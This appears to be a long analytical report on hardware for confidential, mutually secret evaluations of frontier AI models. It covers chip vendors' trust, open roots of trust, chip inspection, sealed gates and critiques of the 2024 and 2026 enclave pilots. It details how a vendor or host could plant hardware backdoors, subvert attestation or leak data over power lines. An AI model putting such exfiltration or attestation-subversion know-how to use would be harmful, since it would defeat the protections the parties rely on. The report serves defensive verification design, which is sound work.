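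Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, also deceived its customers for decades. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines. Some customers had suspected this since the 1990s or earlier, but the company stayed in business. A damaged reputation hurts a vendor more slowly than people who rely on the reputation argument assume, particularly when its customers have few alternatives.

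An intelligence service could well decide that stealing a frontier model's weights is worth the risk of being caught. The chip maker's reputation is therefore a good reason for a state to expect honest treatment in routine tests, but a poor reason to load its most valuable model.

### Chinese enclave hardware

Hygon, a Chinese processor maker, sells server chips that can run confidential virtual machines. Its processors are based on AMD's first Zen generation, which AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. Hygon's enclave technology, CSV, closely resembles AMD's SEV, but it uses China's national cryptographic standards and Hygon's own root key. Later versions also encrypt the processor's registers and restrict the hypervisor's access to the virtual machine's memory.

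For a Hygon chip, a verifier would use much the same checklist as for an AMD chip, but Hygon, which answers to the Chinese government, would hold every power in the table. Independent researchers have also done less public testing of Hygon's chips, so a short list of known attacks is weak evidence that the chips are safer than AMD's.

The shared ancestry of AMD's and Hygon's chips is also a concern, because the example key that Google's researchers found was in a Zen 1 chip, the generation that AMD licensed. Hygon should show how its own chips check microcode before anyone treats the two companies as independent.

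The larger gap is in accelerators. In 2024, researchers at Huawei described Ascend-CC, a design that would let the company's Ascend AI chips encrypt a model and attest to its work even if the host's processor can't be trusted, and tested it with Llama models. But no Chinese accelerator appears to offer a confidential mode that outsiders can buy, verify and attack as they can Nvidia's. For now, a confidential test on purely Chinese hardware would probably have to run on processors alone, which is practical only for small models.

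### Ways to depend less on one vendor

| Arrangement | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each party verifies reports itself | False answers from a verification service | False certificates, altered firmware, copied keys |
| Offline certificates | Refusal or sudden revocation; the vendor does not learn when the test takes place | A key stolen after the download |
| Jointly held keys | One institution acting alone | Whatever the chip itself can read |
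| One side's chips for the results it must believe | That side's doubts about the score | The other side's secrets |
| The same test on two vendors' machines | A false score from either vendor | Two places from which secrets can leak |

The first two arrangements take almost no effort, and every evaluation should use them. The parties can download the certificates for the chosen chips in advance, exchange copies, and agree on how to treat a later revocation. They should still fetch the latest revocation list on the day of the run. If the vendor revokes the chosen chip's certificate just beforehand, the parties can postpone and ask the vendor why.

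Joint control is most useful for the vendor's certification key. The vendor could split it among institutions in several countries, so that no certificate is valid unless, say, three of five help sign it. This would make false certificates much harder to issue, but no major vendor seems to offer it, and it would not affect copies of keys already inside chips. Splitting the key to the weights between the two parties helps even less against a vendor, because the enclave has to reassemble that key to run the model, and a chip with a backdoor can read it then.

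Using one side's chips satisfies only that side. Suppose a Chinese institute tests an American model on Chinese hardware. The institute can trust the score and doesn't have to worry about its test questions leaking, but the American developer has to load its weights onto chips from a vendor it distrusts. On American hardware, the positions are reversed.

### Two vendors: a truer score and a likelier leak

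Suppose each vendor is corrupt with chance p, independently of the other, and that a corrupt vendor will both falsify the score and steal any secrets it can reach. With a single vendor, both dangers have chance p. If the parties instead run the test on two vendors' machines and accept the result only when both agree, a false score requires both vendors to be corrupt, which has chance p². But a single corrupt vendor is enough for a leak, and the chance of that is

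1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

or about 2p when p is small. For p = 10%, a second vendor cuts the chance of accepting a false score from 10% to 1% and raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 19%. The gain and the loss are both nine points. They match however closely the vendors are linked, because the chance that both are corrupt and the chance that at least one is always add up to 2p. A second, equally trusted vendor is therefore worth adding only if a false score would do more harm than a leak.

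Links between the vendors shrink both effects. If ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the chance that both are corrupt is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Vendors (p = 10%) | False score accepted | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 19% |
| Two, half correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, controlled by the same government (ρ = 1) | 10% | 10% |

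To a Chinese verifier, Intel and AMD may look much like the last row.

Real machines are riskier than this table suggests, because each contains a processor and a GPU, and either maker could be corrupt. If each maker independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, one machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU has a 19% chance of producing a false score. Adding a machine with an AMD processor and another Nvidia GPU only cuts that to about 11%, since Nvidia can falsify both results, and it raises the chance of a leak from 19% to 27%. Getting most of the benefit of a second machine requires a second maker of confidential GPUs.

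The check for agreement also needs a tolerance, because even honest runs on different chips will not match exactly. For 1,000 questions and a model that gets about 70% right, the difference between two honest scores can have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. A corrupt vendor could therefore shift its score by a few points without being caught. It could also report nonsense to spoil a result it disliked.

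In evaluations between states, the two sides also disagree about how likely each vendor is to be corrupted. Suppose an American vendor and a Chinese vendor each supply a whole machine. An American model owner might put the chance of corruption at 2% for the American vendor and 40% for the Chinese one, while a Chinese evaluator puts it at 40% for the American vendor and 5% for the Chinese one.

| Danger, as the party sees it | American machine only | Both machines |
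|---|---|---|
| Owner: the weights leak | 2% | 41% |
| Owner: a false score | 2% | 0.8% |
| Evaluator: the test leaks | 40% | 43% |
| Evaluator: a false score | 40% | 2% |

By its own estimates, the evaluator gets a believable score at almost no extra risk to its questions, while the owner takes on nearly all the added risk. The percentages are invented, but the pattern will be the same for any two states that each trust their own vendors and distrust the other's.

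With multiparty computation, machines from two vendors would each hold only one share of the secrets, so a leak would require both vendors to be corrupt. But either vendor could falsify the score unless the protocol catches cheating, and the method is still too slow for large models.

With enclaves, the owner has little reason to accept a second machine without getting something in return. The obvious exchange is for each state to test the other's model on the same terms, which would expose both states' weights to a foreign vendor. They could begin with models a generation old, whose theft would do less damage, and keep their newest models off the other side's chips.

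## Building hardware that both sides can inspect

States that cannot agree on a vendor could try to check the hardware themselves. They would need a design that both can read, evidence that the chip in the server matches it, and signing keys that neither side controls alone. Open designs exist for small security chips, and joint keys are fairly easy to arrange. Nobody yet knows a nondestructive way to show that a finished GPU matches its design.

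### An open design needs an inspected chip

Anyone can check open software by compiling it and comparing hashes, but there is no equivalent hash for a physical chip. Andrew Huang, an engineer known for building open hardware, argued in a 2019 talk that open source is therefore not enough to establish trust in hardware. A factory can add a circuit to a chip without changing the published design files.

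Britain had a similar problem with software. A centre funded by Huawei and overseen by British officials read the source code of the company's telecoms equipment. In 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre still could not be certain that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a factory could weaken a chip's random-number generator by altering only the doping of some transistors (the impurities that make silicon conduct). The wiring looked the same under a microscope and the chip passed its self-test, but an attacker might have to guess only 32 bits of a key instead of 128.

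An open design still lets both sides look for honest mistakes, such as AMD's reuse of an example key, and shows inspectors what the chip should look like.

The keys need separate treatment, because a factory that installs a chip's key can keep a copy. The parties could instead have the chip make a new key in front of them:

k = H(r_A ‖ r_B ‖ r_chip)

Each side enters its own secret random number, r_A or r_B, and the chip adds a third. As long as the chip doesn't leak the key, neither side can calculate it alone, even if the chip's own number is predictable. Both states then certify the matching public key, so they need no certificate from a vendor. Industry standards are moving in this direction. A conference programme from CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware industry group, describes a specification that lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates,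 independent of the vendor's.

### What OpenTitan and Caliptra open up

OpenTitan is a security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor. It stores keys and checks that start-up code carries an approved signature before the code runs. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), a buyer can take ownership of the chip and control its firmware updates without a co-signature from the supplier. Two rivals could hold the owner's key jointly, so that an update runs only if both have signed it.

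The German institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested finished OpenTitan chips with Google and lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains the design. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes exposing the silicon with acid and precision milling, then attacking it with lasers and side-channel measurements. The tests are useful evidence about how well the design resists attack, but the institute does not report comparing the silicon with the open design, so they do not rule out an added circuit.

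Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chip maker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established it in 2022. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, uses a standard scheme called DICE, which works roughly like this:

1. Fuses in each chip hold the seed of a unique secret, s₀.
2. At power-on, Caliptra combines the secret with a hash of the next piece of its own firmware to make a new secret, and repeats this for each layer: sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, H(codeᵢ₊₁)). It derives its signing keys from these secrets.
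3. The rest of the chip sends Caliptra hashes of the code and settings it loads.
4. Caliptra stores the hashes and signs them when a verifier asks for a report.

Step 2 improves on AMD's current processors, whose signing key depends on the firmware's version number but not on its contents. If a vendor gave one server a special build of Caliptra's firmware, that server would have a different signing key and report a different hash. The vendor would have to alter the silicon to hide the change.

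Step 3 is weaker because Caliptra relies on the surrounding chip to send accurate hashes. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the host chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure. In a newer "subsystem" mode, Caliptra controls secure start-up for the whole chip, which should leave less room for false reports. The specification excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, and it leaves security during manufacturing to the manufacturer.

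| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate chip | Block inside a larger chip |
| Where it ships in 2026 | Chromebooks since March, made by Nuvoton; Google planned to add its data centres later in the year | A server security chip from Axiado; apparently no confirmed confidential processor or GPU yet |
| What is open | Logic design, firmware and tests | Logic design, firmware and tests |
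| What stays closed | The factory's cell library, flash memory and analogue circuits | The physical layout, and the memory, fuses and noise source that each chip maker supplies |

The entry for Axiado is based on the company's own description. Axiado says it has demonstrated its version of Caliptra with AMD-based cloud servers. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that other chips with Caliptra would start to appear in 2026.

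The closed noise source matters because reviewing the open logic cannot rule out predictable random numbers. A foreign state could also worry about who controls the project. Anyone may contribute to the design or use it, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. All four are American. A Chinese chip maker could copy the design and maintain its own version, but the two sides would then have to review both designs.

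#### Why the GPU stays closed

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete Caliptra subsystem. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so Caliptra would make up less than 0.01% of the transistors in a GPU that size.

The other 99.99% of the chip would include the circuits that read the weights and the test questions. A hidden circuit there could copy data or change answers even while Caliptra correctly signed the hash of the GPU's firmware. The open block therefore protects the parties from altered firmware, provided the chip reports it accurately, but not from altered silicon.

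### Looking inside a finished chip

Huang's 2023 paper *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* describes a cheap way to check silicon without damaging it. Silicon is nearly transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres, so an inspector can shine this light through the back of a chip and photograph the circuits with a slightly modified digital camera. Large processors and GPUs usually sit face down on their circuit boards, so removing the cooler and any metal lid exposes the back.

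The wavelength limits the detail. The smallest distance a lens can resolve is about

d = λ / (2 · NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With an NA of 0.5, d is about 1 micrometre. An H100 packs its transistors into 814 square millimetres, or about 100 per square micrometre, so every point in the picture would cover about 100 transistors. The image could reveal an unexpected block of memory but not a few changed wires.

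Huang therefore combines the infrared image with a test of the chip's behaviour. A tester loads a known pattern into the chip's storage cells, runs the clock for one step, reads the cells, and compares them with a simulation of the open design. A doctored chip could detect the test and return correct answers from a hidden clean copy of the circuit, but that copy would take up space and should show up in the infrared image. The method is convincing for a small, open chip with fairly large features. It doesn't work for an H100, because nobody outside Nvidia has the complete design to simulate.

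Feeding a chip ordinary inputs and checking its outputs is a much weaker test than inspecting the chip itself, because a hidden circuit might act only when it receives a particular 128-bit number. A million chips, each trying a billion numbers per second, would need about 10¹⁶ years to try every possible 128-bit number.

Electron microscopes show far more detail but destroy the chip, because the inspector has to grind or etch away material to expose each layer. In a 2023 study, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested the method on four chips. One team secretly changed the design files in 40 places, and the other team's software found 37 of the changes by comparing the files with microscope images. The three changes it missed were all on the newest chip, from the 28-nanometre generation. The software also raised about 500 false alarms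 among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. An H100 is several generations newer and has many more cells.

X-rays can image a chip's wiring in three dimensions. In 2019, a team from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California imaged part of a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The scan took about 60 hours for an area 40 micrometres across and required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. At that speed, scanning an area the size of an H100 would take roughly 4,400 years. Even a thousand times faster, it would take more than four years per chip. The team also had to thin the silicon, so the chip would have been unusable afterwards.

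| Method | Detail | Destroys the chip? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared through the back | About 1 micrometre | No | Small changes to wires or transistors |
| Self-test against a simulation | Individual storage cells | No | Hidden circuits that detect the test |
| Electron microscope | Individual cells at 28 nanometres | Yes | Some subtle changes, including to doping |
| X-ray scan | 18.9 nanometres | In practice, yes | Anything outside the small area scanned |

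Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two such chips are identical either, so a clean inspection of one provides only statistical evidence about another.

### How many chips to destroy

Suppose the parties buy 1,000 GPUs, 10 of which someone has doctored, and can reliably recognise a doctored chip by taking it apart. If they destroy n chips chosen at random, the chance of missing all 10 is

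(990 choose n) / (1,000 choose n)

where "a choose n" is the number of ways to pick n items from a. The chance of a miss falls to 5% when n reaches 258. At an assumed $35,000 per GPU, the destroyed chips alone would cost about $9 million. If the inspectors recognised a doctored chip only half the time, they would have to destroy more than 500.

A single evaluation server needs only eight GPUs. If 1% of GPUs are compromised and the parties draw eight at random without inspecting them, the chance that all eight are clean is about 0.99⁸, or 92%. For 100 GPUs, it would be about 35%. Random selection therefore protects a small test facility much better than a large data centre.

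An 8% risk may still be too high for a state's most valuable weights, and the parties will not know how many chips a rival has doctored. Finding every doctored chip is unnecessary, however. The rival succeeds only if a doctored chip reaches the server and none turns up among the destroyed ones. For D doctored chips, the chance of this is

(1,000 − D choose n) / (1,000 choose n) − (1,000 − D choose n + 8) / (1,000 choose n + 8)

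This is the chance that the n destroyed chips are all clean minus the chance that those chips and the eight chosen for use are all clean. Doctoring more chips makes it more likely that one reaches the server, but also more likely that the inspectors find one. The table gives the rival's chance of success if it picks the best D.

| GPUs destroyed | Cost at $35,000 each | Rival's best chance of success |
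|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 100% |
| 20 | $0.7 million | 12.5% |
| 50 | $1.75 million | 5.6% |
| 100 | $3.5 million | 3.0% |
| 258 | $9.0 million | 1.3% |

Without inspection, the rival could doctor every chip. Destroying 50 GPUs to inspect them limits the rival's chance of getting a doctored chip into the server undetected to 5.6%, which it reaches by doctoring about 18. The parties could use or resell most of the other GPUs. A pool of 100 would be cheaper to buy, but with 50 destroyed the rival's best chance would be 8%, because a single doctored chip would be more likely to end up in the server.

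These numbers assume that both sides choose the chips together and that nobody can swap them afterwards. The processors, network cards and switches need their own samples. The inspectors must also know what a clean GPU looks like, and only its maker has the full design. If the maker put the same hidden circuit in every H100, opening 258 of them and comparing the pictures would not reveal it. Sampling is thus a reasonable defence against tampering in transit or in one batch, but a poor one against a dishonest designer.

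Reading the design while the chip is being made would solve this, but it would expose the secrets of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Harack and colleagues expect these companies and their governments to resist strongly, because they would see such access as an economic and even military risk.

### A trusted gate around an untrusted GPU

The parties could instead accept that the GPU might have a backdoor and cut off every route by which it could send data out. This idea comes from flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which James Petrie and colleagues set out in a 2024 interim report. In their design, a simpler processor that outsiders can audit sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. It monitors what the chip does and enforces agreed rules. They designed it mainly for rules about how states or companies develop AI, but a similar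 layout would suit a confidential evaluation:

1. Both sides place ordinary GPUs in a sealed enclosure whose only data cable leads to a small computer, the gate.
2. They build the gate from simple chips that both have inspected, and create its keys together.
3. The owner and the evaluator encrypt their files to the gate's key. The gate decrypts them, checks their hashes and passes them to the GPUs.
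4. The GPUs run the test and return the result to the gate.
5. The gate signs the agreed score with the hashes and releases it at a fixed time. It blocks everything else.

The gate can be slow, so its chips can be made with an older factory process that lets inspectors image their circuits. At 1 gigabit per second, loading a terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours, and a secret test of 425 kilobytes would pass through almost instantly. The gate could also use an FPGA, a generic chip whose circuits the buyer defines after purchase. The factory cannot know in advance which part of an FPGA will hold the keys, so a useful backdoor is harder to plant. Huang chose an FPGA for Precursor, an open handheld device, partly for this reason.

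A doctored GPU could still falsify the score. The parties could catch this by repeating the test on another vendor's GPUs inside the same enclosure. A second vendor adds little risk of a leak, because neither vendor's chips can send data out except through a gate that both sides trust.

#### Sealing the room

The enclosure could be a whole room lined with metal. A good shielded room weakens radio signals by about 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The cables and cooling pipes need filters too. In 2018, Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University showed that malicious software could send up to 1,000 bits per second by varying how much power a computer draws from the mains. At that rate, the 3.4-million-bit test in the earlier example would leak in under an hour, and the model's architecture within seconds.

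Batteries or a generator inside the guarded area would prevent data from leaking through the mains power supply. Harack and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only averaged power readings, since detailed readings can reveal data even from a confidential GPU.

No complete facility of this kind seems to exist. However, intelligence services have long used shielded rooms, and the gate needs no new science. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes talks on open hardware for confidential computing and on detecting tampering from a chip's physical properties, and reports that many of the approaches discussed were not ready for use at scale. A prototype for one server would be a much smaller project than fitting every AI chip with such a device.

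#### Running the model on older chips

If the parties also want to inspect the chips that run the model, they could use an older generation. Google's first AI chip, the 2015 TPU, was a 28-nanometre chip with 8 GB of memory, which it could read at 34 GB per second. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need at least 125 of these chips. Reading all the weights once would take about 0.24 seconds, so the chips could generate at most 270 tokens per second when answering 64 questions at a time. The 20-million-token test from the earlier example would take at least 20 hours, compared with 5.6 hours on eight B200s.

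An extra day matters little in a test between states, but in practice the run would take longer because 125 chips exchange a lot of data and need extra memory for the cache. The larger obstacle is that nobody sells an open accelerator of this kind. The consultancy IBS has estimated that designing a 28-nanometre chip costs about $50 million, compared with more than $500 million for a 5-nanometre one. Design and manufacture would probably take several years. Even at 28 nanometres, electron microscopes can miss subtle changes. For most evaluations, ordinary GPUs in a sealed room are the better choice.

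### A data centre that both sides control

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a country aligned with neither side. The two states would build and guard it together, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Either state could wipe the computers if it feared a raid. A facility used only for verification could run without an outside network connection.

They argue that the two sides must check such a facility from the ground up, because software on a compromised machine cannot prove anything:

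1. Inspectors from both sides compare the building and every piece of equipment with agreed plans.
2. Cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors watch for tampering, placed so that they cannot observe the calculations.
3. Both sides read the verification code and use attestation to confirm that the machines run it.
4. Inspectors return when equipment needs replacing, when one side challenges the other, and at random.

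Attestation in step 3 still depends on the chip maker's key. As an independent check, Harack and colleagues suggest adding network devices that record a cryptographic commitment to all traffic. Each side could supply one device and a third party another, and any mismatch between their records would raise an alarm. A dishonest vendor would have to fool devices it did not make. These devices don't need the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might deploy them in as little as several months, but expect new security features inside AI chips to take several years.

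They also think construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, but warn that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The host country could seize the building, so agreeing on a location may take longer than installing the computers. A single evaluation server is a more realistic start than a large centre, because the parties can inspect every cable and select its few chips at random.

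At that scale, who builds the gate matters more than its cost. Harack and colleagues write that the United States once considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's government worried that the devices might let Washington disable the weapons, and neither side could find a way to resolve that worry. A gate supplied entirely by one state would raise the same suspicion. During the Cold War, American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification equipment. Engineers from both countries could likewise design the gate together, monitor its chips during manufacture, and publish the plans so that others can look for weaknesses.

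## Judging the evaluations run so far

The confidential evaluations so far used ordinary commercial clouds, and the participants were on good terms. Nobody has yet run a model evaluation in a facility that both sides built. How much the existing evaluations prove depends on details such as who owned the machine and who read the model's answers.

### Ten questions for the organisers

Most of these questions need only a sentence or two in reply, so organisers who decline to answer one probably have a reason.

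1. Were both secrets real? If the weights or the questions were already public, a successful run shows that the software works, but nobody had a reason to attack it.
2. Who hosted the machine? A host that is also one of the parties controls the power switch and can attempt physical attacks.
3. Who checked the attestation? Ideally, each party checked the processor's original report with its own software.
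4. Could both sides inspect all the code? Unread code is tolerable only if a program that both sides have read cuts it off from the network.
5. Could outsiders rebuild the software and get the same measurement?
6. What left the enclave, and who received it? The answer should cover any report that people wrote afterwards.
7. Was the tested model the one that customers use? A good answer covers the weights, their precision, the system prompt and the safety filters.
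8. How hard did the evaluator try? A list of prompts is a much weaker test than fine-tuning or weeks of skilled probing.
9. Did the parties agree on the number of runs and the form of publication beforehand?
10. Who paid for the evaluation, and who wrote the account of it?

The answers about the host, the attestation and the code have to be considered together. If one party hosts the machine, signs the attestation and supplies code that nobody else can read, the other party's secret depends on the first party's honesty, however good the encryption is.

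### A rehearsal with public files, 2024

In 2024 OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, ran a rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues call it the first practical test they know of that used H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations. The rehearsal was meant to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation, so it used stand-ins for the secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old language model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset.

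Each organisation kept its file on its own server, and the enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of both files, and staff on both sides read and approved the code. The enclave then fetched the real files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time reading, discussing and approving.

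Neither the 71 seconds nor the 28 minutes is much use for planning a real evaluation. Five rows on a tiny model are too little to test speed, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues blame most of the 71 seconds on immature software. The 28 minutes probably greatly understate the human effort. The team had planned to measure how long each organisation took to collect its internal approvals but published no figure. Both sides also used public files, which gave the lawyers little reason to object.

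The rehearsal had a suitable host, because Microsoft owned neither the model nor the test. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that verified the attestation, although the parties could have used a different verifier. Both sides could read all the code they were approving, but this exposed the model's full architecture, which a real owner would want to hide.

The rehearsal therefore supports the claim that two organisations can work through the whole procedure together, but it doesn't show that either would trust it with something valuable. OpenMined acknowledged in 2026 that the central goal, protecting two organisations' actual secrets, had not yet been achieved.

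Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon that marks a secure website. Such an icon might be enough for routine tests between partners, but rivals should want the detail, because the icon would hide the answers to questions 3 to 5.

### The Gemini pilot, 2026

Two years later, evaluators used OpenMined's software with real secrets. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a US nonprofit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. In July and August 2026, AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out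 content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. The enclave protected the prompts only from Google. MLCommons had to trust AVERI with them because AVERI's staff did the encryption.

The pilot ran on a confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud, with Intel TDX and a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. These details reveal a little about the model, whose weights presumably take up less than 80 GB. At 8 bits per weight, the model would have fewer than 80 billion weights. Because the pilot used only one GPU, it provides no evidence about models that need several.

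Both secrets were real, but Google was not risking its best model. Isaac and colleagues call the tested model "frontier class", which is generous. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates its preview to 17 June 2025, more than a year before the pilot. By August 2026 Google had released two later versions, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* compares.

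#### Google could have cheated alone

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the pilot. Some of Google's code stayed hidden because rebuilding Flash-Lite from open-source layers alone would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, though they have validated the process that builds it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

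These gaps are more serious together than separately, because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. It could have read the prompts without Intel's help. It could have signed a statement that an unprotected machine was an enclave, or hidden a back door in the operating system. It could also have used the unread code to copy the prompts out, since the machine had at least one connection to Google's systems, over which it received the weights. As the host, Google could also have attached an interposer to the memory.

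There is no evidence that Google did any of this, and a cloud company would risk a great deal to obtain a set of safety prompts. But the evaluators relied partly on Google's incentives and reputation for protection, much as someone sending a prompt through an API relies on those of a provider that promises not to store it.

The pilot is better evidence of protection against accidental leaks than against deliberate access. If Google set up the enclave as described, its staff would have had to bypass the protection deliberately to see a prompt. Trask and colleagues put much of their emphasis on inadvertent leaks, and the design is convincing as protection against those.

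The pilot hardly tested how well the enclave protects the weights. The weights stayed in Google's cloud, on a machine that AVERI's staff could not touch, so they would have been almost as safe on an ordinary Google server. That protection would matter far more to a model owner whose weights were on somebody else's premises.

Some of the gaps look easy to close. If AVERI checked Intel's original report itself, Google could no longer pass off an unprotected machine as an enclave without a forged or stolen Intel key. A doctored operating system's measurement would also differ from the one Google publishes for all its customers, so Google could not easily prepare a special version for AVERI.

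The unread code is harder to deal with. Google's model server received its prompts through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection to answer them. Blocking its network access once the weights had loaded would therefore be much easier than rewriting the model. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the pilot did this.

#### What came out, and what nobody published

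AVERI's staff graded the individual answers themselves. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest that summarises AVERI's own report on the pilot.

That report also gives the model's owner information that no enclave controls. Describing the subjects on which a model failed reveals something about the questions. AVERI could limit this by reporting only broad categories, but the protection then depends on AVERI writing the report carefully.

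No score from either evaluation has been published. One reason may be that MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results from any part of the benchmark. But Trask and colleagues also leave out the number of prompts, the running time, any measured slowdown, and any signed result or attestation report that a reader could check. They give even fewer details of the Singapore test and don't say who graded it.

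An outsider therefore has to take the participants' word that the evaluations ran as described. Since no model had processed the reserve prompts before, MLCommons could later look for signs of a leak by testing a future Gemini model on prompts that AVERI used and on similar prompts that AVERI did not use. A clearly better result on the used prompts would suggest that they had reached Google's training data. With 500 prompts in each group and a failure rate of around 10%, the gap would have to be about four percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

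#### Was it the model that customers use?

Trask and colleagues do not report comparing the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* says that the company trained the model on its own TPU chips. If Google also serves customers from TPUs, the Nvidia chip in the pilot would have rounded some calculations differently, which can occasionally change an answer. The weights were "uncompressed", but it is unclear whether that means they were more precise than the commercial version's. Trask and colleagues also do not say whether the pilot used the product's system prompt and safety filters.

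These differences may all be small. AVERI could have checked by sending some non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public API. That would have revealed a completely different model, but probably not the same model with more heavily rounded weights.

Both evaluations appear to have used only prompts, which any paying customer can send to this model. The evaluators could keep their questions secret but got no deeper access to the model.

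#### The name "double-blind"

"Mutually confidential" would be a more accurate name for the Gemini pilot than "double-blind". In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the real drug, so that their expectations can't influence the result. In the pilot, Google knew which benchmark AVERI was using, and AVERI's graders knew whose model they were testing. Only each side's files were hidden from the other.

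Knowing which company's model wrote an answer could affect the scores, because people may judge it more strictly or leniently. The organisers could easily add real blinding by having the enclave mix in answers from other models and remove the names before grading.

The claim "world's first" also needs care. Isaac and colleagues' title applies it to double-blind AI evaluations in general, but in the text they limit it to evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The narrower claim seems right, apart from the word "frontier".

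#### The ties between the participants

Participants wrote nearly all the first-hand accounts of the pilot. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work at Google, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. OpenMined names Google among its early funders and thanks Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, for helping guide PySyft over the years.

MINT Research quotes Brundage as saying that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind. This helps explain why AVERI accepted gaps that a competitor or a hostile government would have rejected, but it is no reason to think that anyone misreported the pilot.

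### The cost in staff time

The organisers of both pilots found the computing easier than the rest of the work, but nobody has published the hours or money spent on either pilot. OpenMined says Google's legal, security and engineering staff all took part. In the 2024 rehearsal, each organisation had to set up its own servers and open its firewall to the other.

By a rough estimate, staff time costs far more than renting the GPUs. Suppose each side assigns a lawyer, a security engineer and two programmers for two weeks, at $100 an hour. Eight people working 80 hours each would cost $64,000, more than 200 times the $297 GPU rental in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model. The real staff cost could be several times higher or lower, but it would still far exceed the rental.

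Much of this work should not have to be repeated. Once Google's lawyers and engineers have approved an enclave image and a contract for one evaluator, the next evaluator can start from both. Singapore's institute ran its test after AVERI's, on the same cloud and with the same software, so the organisers may already know how much time this saves. That would be one of the most useful figures to publish, because a method that needs weeks of negotiation for every test will not be used routinely.

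Who pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor may be tempted to accept weak conditions in order to be hired again. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested paying for audits from a pooled industry fund, or letting developers pay on condition that they don't choose the auditor. Either would reduce that temptation, which is a bigger concern for enclave tests than for ordinary ones because few customers will be able to judge the technical conditions themselves.

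### Medical images and agreed test scripts

MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI, began with a different arrangement. Trask and colleagues describe the evaluation as running at the institution that holds the private data, so the data never leave. This suits patient records because, unlike test questions, they cannot be replaced after a leak. But a model owner that sends a hospital an ordinary copy of its model has to trust the hospital with it.

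In 2026 MedPerf also tested encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google service used in the Gemini pilot. This shows that enclave testing is useful for more than language models. It is weaker evidence that such testing would work between rivals, because medical-imaging models are probably much less tempting to steal than frontier models.

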